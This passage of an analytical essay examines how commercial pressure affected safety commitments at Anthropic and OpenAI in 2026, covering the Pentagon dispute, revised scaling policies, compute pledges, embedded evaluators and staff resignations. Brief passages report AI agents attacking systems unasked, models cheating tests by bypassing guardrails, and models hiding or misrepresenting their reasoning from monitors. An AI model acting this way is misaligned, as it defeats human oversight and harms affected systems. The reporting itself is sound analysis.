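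| Rise in annualised revenue in the two weeks to early March | About $5 billion | Mostly reflects other causes |

Anthropic had reason to give the court a high estimate. The Washington judges were less alarmed in April, describing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm", according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. The known losses are modest. One partner with a contract worth several million dollars a year replaced Claude with a competitor for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the sanctions, but Lin's March order came before most of them had to choose.

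The gains are harder to estimate. Goldman reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $19 billion by early March, up 36 percent in two weeks from an implied base of about $14 billion. The government announced its sanctions more than halfway through those two weeks, and Goldman credits demand for coding models for part of the growth. But if sympathy over the dispute produced even a tenth of the increase, it was worth $500 million a year, five times the most that the Pentagon agreement could have paid. By May investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion.

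The known direct losses are therefore probably in the low hundreds of millions of dollars a year at most, and new business may have more than covered them. Nobody has published figures that could settle this. The lasting exclusion from defence work may cost more as the military buys more AI.

Amodei could not count on any of these gains when he refused. Hegseth had told him two days earlier what the punishment would be. If Amodei thought there was a one-in-four chance of sanctions costing $3 billion, he was accepting an expected loss of $750 million in addition to losing the contract. He may have thought Hegseth was bluffing, or that the courts would intervene. Even so, he was taking a large risk with a company preparing to sell shares to the public.

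The self-interested explanation is that refusing suited Anthropic's brand. It was already marketing itself as the "healthy alternative", and had mocked OpenAI at the Super Bowl less than three weeks earlier. Giving in might also have driven away staff who had joined because of its values, and replacing senior researchers could easily cost more than the contract was worth. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, so its position appealed to the people it wanted to hire.

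However, Anthropic did not behave like a company that mainly wanted a public fight. It gave up most of its restrictions, negotiated privately for months, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier, and kept trying to reach a deal after the sanctions. Amodei's concern also predates Anthropic and any need to impress its customers. In 2017, he objected to OpenAI's "Countries Plan" partly because it might lead to human rights atrocities.

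The dispute is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders cared enough about these two limits to risk billions of dollars. It is weaker evidence of their commitment to AI safety in general. Surveillance and autonomous weapons are abuses by people who control AI, whereas Anthropic's founders also feared AI that nobody controls. A company could refuse to help spy on Americans and still train dangerous models as fast as it can.

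### The open-weight letter

In July 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led an open letter urging the American government not to restrict open-weight models. Dozens of others signed, including Google and OpenAI. Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*.

Amodei replied in a blog post that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open models. He described the less capable ones as "a public good", and said that forbidding American companies to use Chinese open models would do little to stop hostile governments. But he wanted tighter controls on what could make powerful models dangerous, including the sale of advanced chips to authoritarian governments. The safety argument for his caution about open weights is that a lab can't take them back once it has released them, and users can remove the safeguards.

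Anthropic also has a commercial interest in restricting powerful open models, because restrictions would protect its prices as well as the public. It earns its money by charging for access to models whose weights it keeps secret, and free models compete with them. It has accused Chinese labs of training cheaper models on Claude's answers, a practice called distillation.

Google and OpenAI also depend on selling access to closed models, yet they signed the letter. This doesn't prove that they care more about openness, because the letter did not require them to release anything, and signing it pleased Nvidia and many developers. Nvidia had an interest in open models because the people who run them need chips.

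Anthropic is not known to have given up a contract by refusing, but it risked the goodwill of developers, officials and business partners a few months before its stock market listing. Axios describes those relationships as strained, although several other disputes contributed. The lasting damage seems small, since Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion.

The refusal is almost no evidence of sincerity, because a lab that feared open weights would have declined to sign, and so might one that only wanted to protect its sales. A cynical company might have signed for the goodwill and lobbied quietly for restrictions, which is the one small point in Anthropic's favour, but stubbornness would explain the refusal equally well.

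Support for rules that would limit Claude itself would be more informative. Anthropic has proposed a regulator, modelled on the US aviation regulator, to check advanced models before release. But when the White House flagged a security vulnerability that summer, Anthropic disputed its severity. The government responded with export controls that took two of Anthropic's most important models, Fable and Mythos, offline for nearly three weeks. Anthropic may have been right about the vulnerability, but it is easier for a lab to endorse outside oversight in general than to accept a particular decision that interrupts its sales.

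## How commercial pressure changes safety commitments

A lab has to keep a safety promise through every later budget and funding round, whereas refusing a contract takes a single decision. Computing costs, competitors' releases, investors' expectations and employees' shares all make the promise harder to keep.

### The bill for computing

Anthropic owes at least $518 billion for infrastructure over about a decade, according to a Reuters report cited in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson, 2026). It must pay about 80 percent of that whether or not it uses the capacity. Spread evenly, the fixed part comes to roughly $3.5 billion a month. Many of its large customers reportedly have no long-term contracts, so they could leave while Anthropic still owed these payments.

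If Anthropic held back a model for two months, it would still owe about $7 billion for computing. It could use the chips for older models or safety tests, but it would have to pay the bill without the new model's revenue. A lab makes a future pause expensive when it signs a contract for computing capacity, even if nobody argues against safety at the time.

OpenAI has less income to cover its bills. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that it took in $10 billion in the third quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, so it spent about two dollars for every dollar it earned. Peterson cites a Financial Times report on a private presentation that projected a cash deficit of $278 billion for 2026 to 2030. OpenAI needs investors to cover that gap, which gives them influence over the company even without votes.

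### What investors have paid for

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its stock market listing on 19 November and another $26 billion in a private share sale, according to NPR. It ended its first day of trading worth about $1.75 trillion. The shares then dipped below their $83 offer price (Parekh 2026, *AI*, citing Reuters). *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan 2026) puts the company's later value closer to $1 trillion. That looks too low, because the offer price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, but the two figures may count shares differently.

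In June, OpenAI filed preliminary papers for its own listing, and in September Altman said the company had delayed it. The figures below come from different dates, and the two companies may count sales through cloud partners differently.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Last private valuation used by Peterson | $965 billion (May 2026) | $852 billion (March 2026) |
| Annualised revenue | Above $47 billion (May 2026) | About $50 billion (November 2026, reported by The Wall Street Journal) |
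| Operating loss | Over $8 billion in 2025 | $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, adjusted |
| Yearly revenue needed in ten years to justify the valuation | $386 billion to $1.47 trillion | $347 billion to $1.32 trillion |

The last row is Peterson's calculation. He starts from the price investors paid and works backwards to the revenue that would justify it. Most of the price depends on what happens after the tenth year, and he values that part as

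R × m × (1 + g) ÷ (r − g) ÷ (1 + r)¹⁰

where R is revenue in year ten, m is the share of it left over as cash, g is later growth and r is the yearly return investors demand. In his more demanding case for Anthropic, R is $1.47 trillion, m is 25 percent, g is 2 percent and r is 15 percent. The formula then gives about $712 billion, or roughly three quarters of the $965 billion valuation.

We can use the same numbers to estimate what a delay costs shareholders. If Anthropic received every future dollar six weeks late and nothing else changed, its value would fall by about 1.6 percent, or $28 billion at the first-day price. If the delay let a rival permanently take a tenth of its business, the loss would be about six times as large. Investors therefore have much more reason to worry about losing the lead than about the delay itself.

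On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed work on its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading, to $98.85, according to Parekh. Investors did not obviously punish the delay, though one morning's trading proves little and they may have been reacting to something else. A longer delay, with a rival's better model already on sale, would be a harder test of their tolerance.

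### Rivals' releases

Suppose two labs have each finished a model and must choose whether to release it now or test it for three more months. The figures are illustrative and show what each choice is worth to the first lab.

| First lab's choice | Rival tests | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Test | 10 | 3 |
| Release | 12 | 6 |

The first lab does better by releasing, whatever the rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both release and get 6, although both would have got 10 by testing. If each lab promised to test as long as the other did, both could get 10, but each would need to see what the other was doing. Altman recently called the competition a "race dynamic in the fog of war", according to NPR.

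This reasoning assumes that one more untested model adds little danger. If the first lab believed that its own release would do harm worth 5, it would subtract 5 from both figures in the bottom row, and testing would be better whatever the rival did. A lab that says it can't stop unless its rivals do is therefore also claiming that its own restraint would prevent little harm.

### Employees' shares

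NPR reports that Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion of its equity, or about $44 million each on average. If that total includes the seven founders, who own more than $20 billion each, the average for everyone else is at most about $17 million. Employees other than the founders could sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day.

An employee who sold a tenth of $17 million in shares would still hold $15.3 million. A safety decision that lowered the share price by 5 percent would cost that person $765,000. This could affect how employees judge a borderline test result, even without bribes or threats. In 2023, OpenAI's staff had a valuable share sale pending when they threatened to leave unless Altman returned.

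Wealth can also make employees more independent, since someone with several million dollars in the bank can afford to resign. The effect probably depends on how much of their equity they have already sold.

The founders' promise to give away 80 percent of their shares reduces what they personally gain from a high share price. But a founder who plans to spend billions on good causes may come to see a higher share price as a way of helping people. Anthropic matches shares its employees pledge to charity and has pledged at least 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund, according to Huamani, so charities also have an interest in its success.

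### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, originally required stricter safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. For example, a model that could help people with modest resources make biological weapons needed better protection against misuse and theft. Anthropic was supposed to stop if it didn't have the safeguards ready.

| Version | Anthropic's wording | When it could do less |
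|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | The system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fall behind | In an extreme emergency, such as reckless development by a rogue state |
| May 2025 | A commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards | If a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards |
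| February 2026 | Anthropic recommends strict safeguards for the whole industry but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" | Whenever it is not confident that relevant rivals are following them too |

The 2023 quotation appears in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The 2025 wording comes from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), and the last comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

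In February 2026, Anthropic turned an exception it had already written into the general rule, so the change was less sudden than the headlines suggested. It had previously written that if a competitor went ahead without safeguards, Anthropic's own contribution to the danger would be small and it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". It promised to admit this publicly and press the government to act.

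Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that it was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Governments had moved slowly. Some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company, since the research organisation RAND considers security against the most capable states "currently not possible".

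The company emphasized competition more in its comments to the press. It told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

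Anthropic also added duties. It must publish reports on the risks of its models every three to six months, explain where its safeguards fall short of what it recommends for the industry, and sometimes submit the reports to outside reviewers. It must also publish a list of safety goals, which it calls "not hard commitments". It still met one of these goals in October, almost three months early, by building an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026).

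Critics objected that Anthropic had encouraged people to rely on the older promise. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one recalled employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses sailing past the Sirens. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads the new version as replacing hard barriers with arguments that the company itself finds reasonable.

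Anthropic acknowledged that no lab had yet been left behind because it paused. It changed the promise before the promise was tested. That was more honest than waiting and then breaking it, but it also meant that no one could see whether Anthropic would keep the promise when doing so required a sacrifice. Anthropic has kept editing the policy since, and had reached version 3.4 by July 2026.

### OpenAI's clause on rivals

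OpenAI's first framework, published as a trial version in December 2023, allowed the company to release a model only if its remaining risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and to develop it further only if that risk was "high" or lower. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced these fixed limits with a requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which leaves more to judgement.

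The 2025 version also said that OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI reasoned that its own precautions can prevent less harm once a dangerous system is available elsewhere.

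In 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a careful rival that was close to succeeding and to assist it instead. Its 2025 clause doesn't contradict that promise, because it concerns careless rivals, but it lets OpenAI respond to them by relaxing its own safety requirements.

Stelling and colleagues found similar provisions elsewhere. Google DeepMind's current framework lets it consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models, and Meta's main threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely" make a catastrophe possible. Such rules can weaken one another. Suppose three labs protect their models at levels of 80, 70 and 50, and each promises only to stay above the weakest. If the third drops to 20, the others can drop to 21 without breaking their promises. OpenAI's condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI itself decides whether the condition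 is met.

### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team, led by Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years. The promise covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by then, though many people remembered it as a fifth of all the company's computing power.

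That difference became large. By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI's computing power grew about seventeenfold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. A fifth of the 2023 amount would have been only about 1.2 percent of the 2025 amount. (The true share could be higher if "secured" included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.)

In May 2024, Fortune cited people familiar with the work of OpenAI's Superalignment team, who said that the team never received the computing power it was promised and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI had just dissolved the team after both of its leaders left, less than a year after announcing it. Jan Leike, one of those leaders, wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

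That August, Altman described the promise as at least 20 percent of computing resources for "safety efforts across the entire company". OpenAI told US senators that the promise had always covered the whole company, not just one team. In the original announcement, however, OpenAI had promised the computing power for one problem, aligning superintelligence, and introduced a new team to solve it. Under the broader reading, OpenAI could count product safety work it would have done anyway toward the promise.

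OpenAI reinterpreted the pledge rather than arguing that it had been a mistake, and is not known to have published figures showing whether it kept the pledge under either interpretation. A promise of chips is unusually easy to check from inside a company, because engineers record who uses them. It is also easy to break gradually, because each refused request looks like an ordinary decision about priorities.

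### How the frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues, mostly at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the published frameworks of 12 companies against practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave each company a score from 0 to 100 percent on each of 65 criteria, grouped into four equally weighted areas. Firm promises earned higher scores than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two others reviewed the scores.

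| Company | Overall | Finding risks | Analysing risks | Reducing risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Median of all 12 | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |

A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so the industry could make much stronger promises using practices that already exist. Every company scored below 25 percent on stating, in terms outsiders could verify, how much risk it would accept.

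The scores measure what companies promise on paper, so a lab would do well with a detailed document it ignored and badly with a vague one, however careful its staff were. The one-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is not meaningful, given how much judgement went into the scoring. SaferAI also helped to write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third. Anthropic's lead is based on the May 2025 version of its framework, from before it removed the pause. The 2026 version would probably lose points for weaker commitments and gain some for its reports and outside reviews.

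The study also tracked two revisions during 2025. xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind had defined one danger threshold partly as a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace of AI progress, but replaced this with a vaguer reference to "historical rates". Neither company clearly explained its changes, whereas Anthropic explained its 2026 revision at length.

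California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own safety framework. The sum is trivial for these companies, but the rule gives their lawyers a reason to prefer promises that are hard to violate.

### The calls to slow down

In September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on AI companies to slow down. He argued that AI had started to speed up its own development, a process called recursive self-improvement, and pointed to an incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones, but that an extra year or two would now be very useful.

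Amodei proposed that labs admit outside evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that governments then seek a deal with authoritarian countries. Anthropic committed only to admitting outside evaluators. Altman and Musk responded favourably. In November Altman said that "more caution, not less caution, is warranted".

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow, and that the industry should not regulate itself. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If so, Anthropic would give up little by supporting it, and its support is weak evidence of sincerity. A leading company may even benefit from an agreement that stops others from catching up. Amodei could still be right that the world needs such an agreement, and he did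 ask governments to enforce it.

The unilateral steps in Amodei's second essay require a greater sacrifice. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, admits that leading the industry helps Anthropic influence other labs but also makes the field move faster. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, the six-week training delay was mainly meant to protect the next model from theft and improve its alignment, and no security incident had prompted it. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Outsiders can't tell when training would otherwise have begun.

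Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that if six more generations of models led to disaster, the 14-day waits would postpone it by only 84 days. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop, regardless of what its rivals do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes a related objection that Anthropic's race to the top encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards safety. He considers Anthropic's safety standards far too low to make that worthwhile.

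### Evaluators inside the labs

Conditional promises work only if someone can check them, so the evaluators may matter more than the 14 days. Anthropic announced in October that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, access much like that of employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can remove confidential information. OpenAI followed in November with agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each covering a limited area. OpenAI can also remove confidential information, and can ask the evaluators to delay publication.

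METR's first major result was awkward for Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

The estimate rests mainly on an index that combines many benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a central figure of 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that messier real-world work may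 not have sped up as much.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic wanted to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That is a sensible safety reason, but a company protecting its trade secrets would want to withhold the same information.

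In February Anthropic set a danger threshold at the point where a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one, and promised extra precautions beyond it. By August it had updated this threshold, according to its *Risk Report* (2026). That month it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR thought "roughly two" would have informed readers better.

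METR's finding does not prove that Anthropic had crossed the February threshold. METR used a different period for comparison, and if AI caused 80 percent of the acceleration, AI alone would bring the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. But a company close to a threshold it set for itself has an incentive to describe its position favourably.

The finding shows how small the six-week delay is. If Anthropic made no progress for six weeks in a year, a doubled pace would fall to about 1.8 times the old one. To return to the old pace, it would have to stop for half the year. The finding does not show that Amodei's essays were insincere, since he gave the acceleration as his main reason for slowing down and the delay began after METR had finished.

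Amodei made a similar comparison when he told CNBC that Anthropic used to drive at 60 miles an hour, could now drive at 200, and was choosing perhaps 90. METR's estimate is about 120 on that scale. Benchmark scores may not measure exactly what he meant by speed, but repeating METR's study in 2027 could show whether Anthropic had slowed down.

### Why a promise becomes weaker

A company may weaken a safety promise because it no longer cares about the underlying value, because it has learned that the rule was badly designed, or because it still wants the rule but fears losing to competitors. It will usually say that the rule was badly designed, so outsiders need other evidence to judge the real reason.

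| Evidence | Badly made rule | Yielding to competition | Abandoned value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal records | Staff tried to apply the rule and failed | Managers discussed rivals' releases | Managers cut safety work even where no rival was close |
| The replacement | Protects as well in another way | Weaker until rivals accept the same rule | Weaker, with little to replace it |
| A law that binds every lab | The company supports a better-designed version | The company welcomes it and restores its promise | The company lobbies against it or looks for loopholes |

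Anthropic seems to have dropped its commitment to pause partly because it learned from experience and partly because it yielded to commercial pressure. It did have trouble with biological tests, but uncertainty about whether a model is dangerous could just as well justify pausing earlier. The decision not to pause unilaterally follows from its argument about competitors. Its new reports, the six-week delay and its support for binding rules are evidence that it still cares about safety. If Congress imposed a long waiting period on all labs and Anthropic then restored a firm promise to pause, the case that it had yielded to commercial pressure would be much stronger.

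OpenAI's clause on rivals sets conditions for yielding to competitive pressure. To judge its computing pledge, an outsider would need records of which teams asked for chips and how the chips were allocated. If product teams took the chips whenever a competitor released something, competition would be the likely reason for any shortfall in the safety team's share. If managers refused the safety team's requests even when chips were plentiful, they probably never considered the pledge very important. Google DeepMind gave no clear reasons for its vaguer thresholds, so there is little basis for choosing among the three explanations.

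The embedded evaluators are the first outsiders who can see some of these records, but for now the labs can remove the most revealing parts before the public reads them.

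## Dissent over safety inside OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic can remove confidential information from its embedded evaluators' reports, but its employees see much of that information in their daily work. Many of them joined because the company promised to put safety first. NPR reports that when Anthropic's shares began trading in November, Dario Amodei told an audience at the Nasdaq exchange that "an obsession with safety and public benefit" had been in the company's DNA from the start. Employees can reasonably ask whether a rushed test is consistent with that statement, whereas staff at a company that promised only to make money would need a different basis for objecting.

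OpenAI's mission, that AGI should benefit all of humanity, gives its staff a similar standard. But both companies' values are so broad that two employees can appeal to the same value and want opposite things. The people who dissented publicly in 2026 seldom accused their employer of breaking a specific promise, and more often argued that it could be dangerous even if it kept its promises.

### Two resignations in February

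On 16 February, Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that researchers responsible for safety guardrails at leading labs had publicly quit within the past week. The best known was Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic. In a letter posted on X, he wrote that the world was in peril from several connected crises, of which AI was only one. He said he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, and that people at Anthropic constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. He gave no examples. He also said he hoped to study poetry. Anthropic told CNN that it was grateful for his work and that he had not been its head of safety.

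Later that month Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. Sharma did not mention the policy, and there is no public evidence that it was his reason.

Zoë Hitzig, an economist, left OpenAI the same week and explained why in The New York Times. People had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, and she feared what would happen once OpenAI sold advertising alongside those conversations. She expected the first advertisements to follow OpenAI's rules but thought later ones might not, because the income would give the company a growing reason to override them.

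OpenAI's promise to keep advertisements from influencing ChatGPT's answers doesn't really address Hitzig's prediction that the company would later weaken its rules. Her worry was also very different from a fear of AI escaping human control, so the February resignations were hardly a single protest over safety.

### Jacob Coxon

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote on X. His post had more than 115 million views by the next day, according to *Scoop*, Mills's (2026) interview with him for Axios.

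According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure the labs were under, though he did not claim it was fake. Researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not decide by themselves whether to build AI this powerful.

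Coxon's former colleagues gave him more support than a departing critic usually gets. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend), wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads work at Anthropic on supervising advanced models, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more concerned.

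MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report, notes that neither company immediately responded to requests for comment. Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". The company is not publicly known to have formally answered Coxon, so Hubinger's post is the closest thing to a reply, and he described his estimate as personal.

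In *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) mention the familiar objection that such warnings are hype meant to raise the companies' valuations. They take the warnings seriously, but admit that outsiders can't validate them. The objection is weakest against Coxon. He left two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested, giving up a stake in a company that was about to go public. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he criticised OpenAI just as harshly, and the slowdown he wanted would probably lower the value of both companies.

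His sacrifice is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, but it doesn't show that he knew Anthropic well. He had been there only four months, and told Mills he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried about what would come next, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China could help people justify pushing ahead.

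By November he had become less charitable. In a talk at Stanford, he said the labs "only give lip service to slowing down" so that their employees will not leave en masse (Grayson, 2026, *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown*). Three weeks later, Amodei announced a six-week training delay, which is small but more than lip service.

Coxon wants governments to limit training to 5 percent of AI computing power, with an international body checking how companies use their chips. The effect would depend largely on what counted as training. Final training runs for released models took about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and a smaller share of its total computing, so a limit on those runs alone might only have halved the computing they used. If the limit also covered experiments, it would have stopped most of the company's research.

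### David Robinson

David Robinson led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team until he resigned in the autumn and published his reasons in The Atlantic. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, quotes him as writing that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error". He thought this approach had stopped working as models became more capable, and cited the company's failure to keep its AI from going rogue during tests. He wrote that his former colleagues were smart and hardworking, but that OpenAI was rushing from one launch to the next without enough care.

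He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, which use slow planning and layers of backup so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. The comparison is useful for containing a model during tests, where engineers can add independent barriers, but less useful for predicting what a new model will do. Nuclear engineers know fairly well how an overheating reactor behaves, while AI researchers often discover a model's abilities only after training it.

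OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. That same week it shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had failed the company's own safety tests.

The cancelled launch counts in OpenAI's favour, since the company gave up a product because of a test result. But Robinson could reply that a test just before launch is only one safeguard, and that the incidents he cited happened earlier, while OpenAI was still testing its models. He also criticised OpenAI's stated principle that releasing models gradually lets society learn from small mistakes. He argued that some mistakes are no longer small, so OpenAI could follow this principle faithfully and still be careless.

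### Researchers who stayed

Most employees who objected did not resign. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes a small group of elite researchers who challenged executives at OpenAI and other labs. Some had pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars and favourable vesting schedules, and the companies let them speak fairly freely on X. Very few people can do their work, so executives had good reason to keep them happy.

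Dissenters at OpenAI seem to have won some concessions. Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill in California on independent audits. Researchers and other employees told Curi that they had helped move the company away from resisting regulation. OpenAI's spokesperson welcomed the internal debate but said its policies ultimately followed from what it was seeing in its own technology.

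Each side has a reason to prefer its own explanation, since employees like to think they were influential and a company doesn't want to look as if its staff can easily pressure it. Curi also reports a third possibility, that executives thought some regulation was inevitable and decided to shape it. The cancelled donation is the best evidence of staff influence because the researchers had objected to that group in particular.

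More than 1,000 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a petition in favour of "pacing the frontier". That is a lot of people to criticise their own industry in public, but a small share of the companies' staff, since Anthropic alone has about 5,300 employees. In 2023, more than 90 percent of OpenAI's staff signed the letter demanding Altman's return. That letter protected the value of their shares, whereas a slowdown might reduce it, so a signature on the petition is probably better evidence of conviction than one on the letter.

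On 1 October OpenAI dismissed three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, saying they had broken the "deep level of trust" needed to keep its systems safe. Curi treats the dismissals as a limit on dissent. A lab with dangerous models needs to keep secrets, and would dismiss an employee for leaking them even if that employee had no complaints about the company. But someone who wants to warn the public about an unreleased model usually knows about it only through confidential work, so strict secrecy also protects the company from criticism.

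Some officials in Washington complained that researchers had made the companies inconsistent. One source close to the administration said the researchers had "neutered" OpenAI, although a White House official called the company an incredible partner. Anthropic's researchers also complicated its attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon. Staff power is a poor substitute for government, even when the staff are right, because the public has no more say over these researchers than over the founders.

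### Models that staff do not want to release

In a second Axios report, published in *Scoop* on 24 November (Mills, 2026), more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI said that many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be safely released. Some sources thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

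They gave two technical reasons. First, reinforcement learning rewards models for passing tests, and more capable models are better at earning the reward by cheating, sometimes by bypassing safety guardrails. Second, researchers have relied on models writing out their reasoning so that people or other programs can check it for signs of trouble. According to the sources, the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version, which would make this check least reliable for those models, where it is most needed.

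One proposal was to keep future frontier models inside the companies and sell products based on the models' work. Staff could defend this on safety grounds. They could also oppose it by citing OpenAI's Charter, which promises to avoid concentrating power. Exclusive use of the world's strongest AI would give a few companies an enormous advantage over everyone else.

Anthropic's spokesperson answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility began in training. This is a strong point, because unreleased models were behind some of the industry's worst incidents, including an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

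Neither company denied that its staff were worried. But the sources were anonymous, and being "familiar with" a debate can mean having heard about it secondhand. Even if all two dozen worked at Anthropic, they would be less than half a percent of its staff, and worried employees are more likely to talk to reporters. No reliable survey shows how many employees are satisfied with their lab's approach to safety. High staff retention wouldn't show that they are satisfied either, since Hubinger stayed at Anthropic while estimating the risk of extinction at above 10 percent.

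The dissenters also disagree about management. Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, but Marks had written that more senior people were more concerned. Both accounts could be right if senior people are frightened but continue anyway, as Coxon complained.

### Anthropic's culture after 5,000 employees

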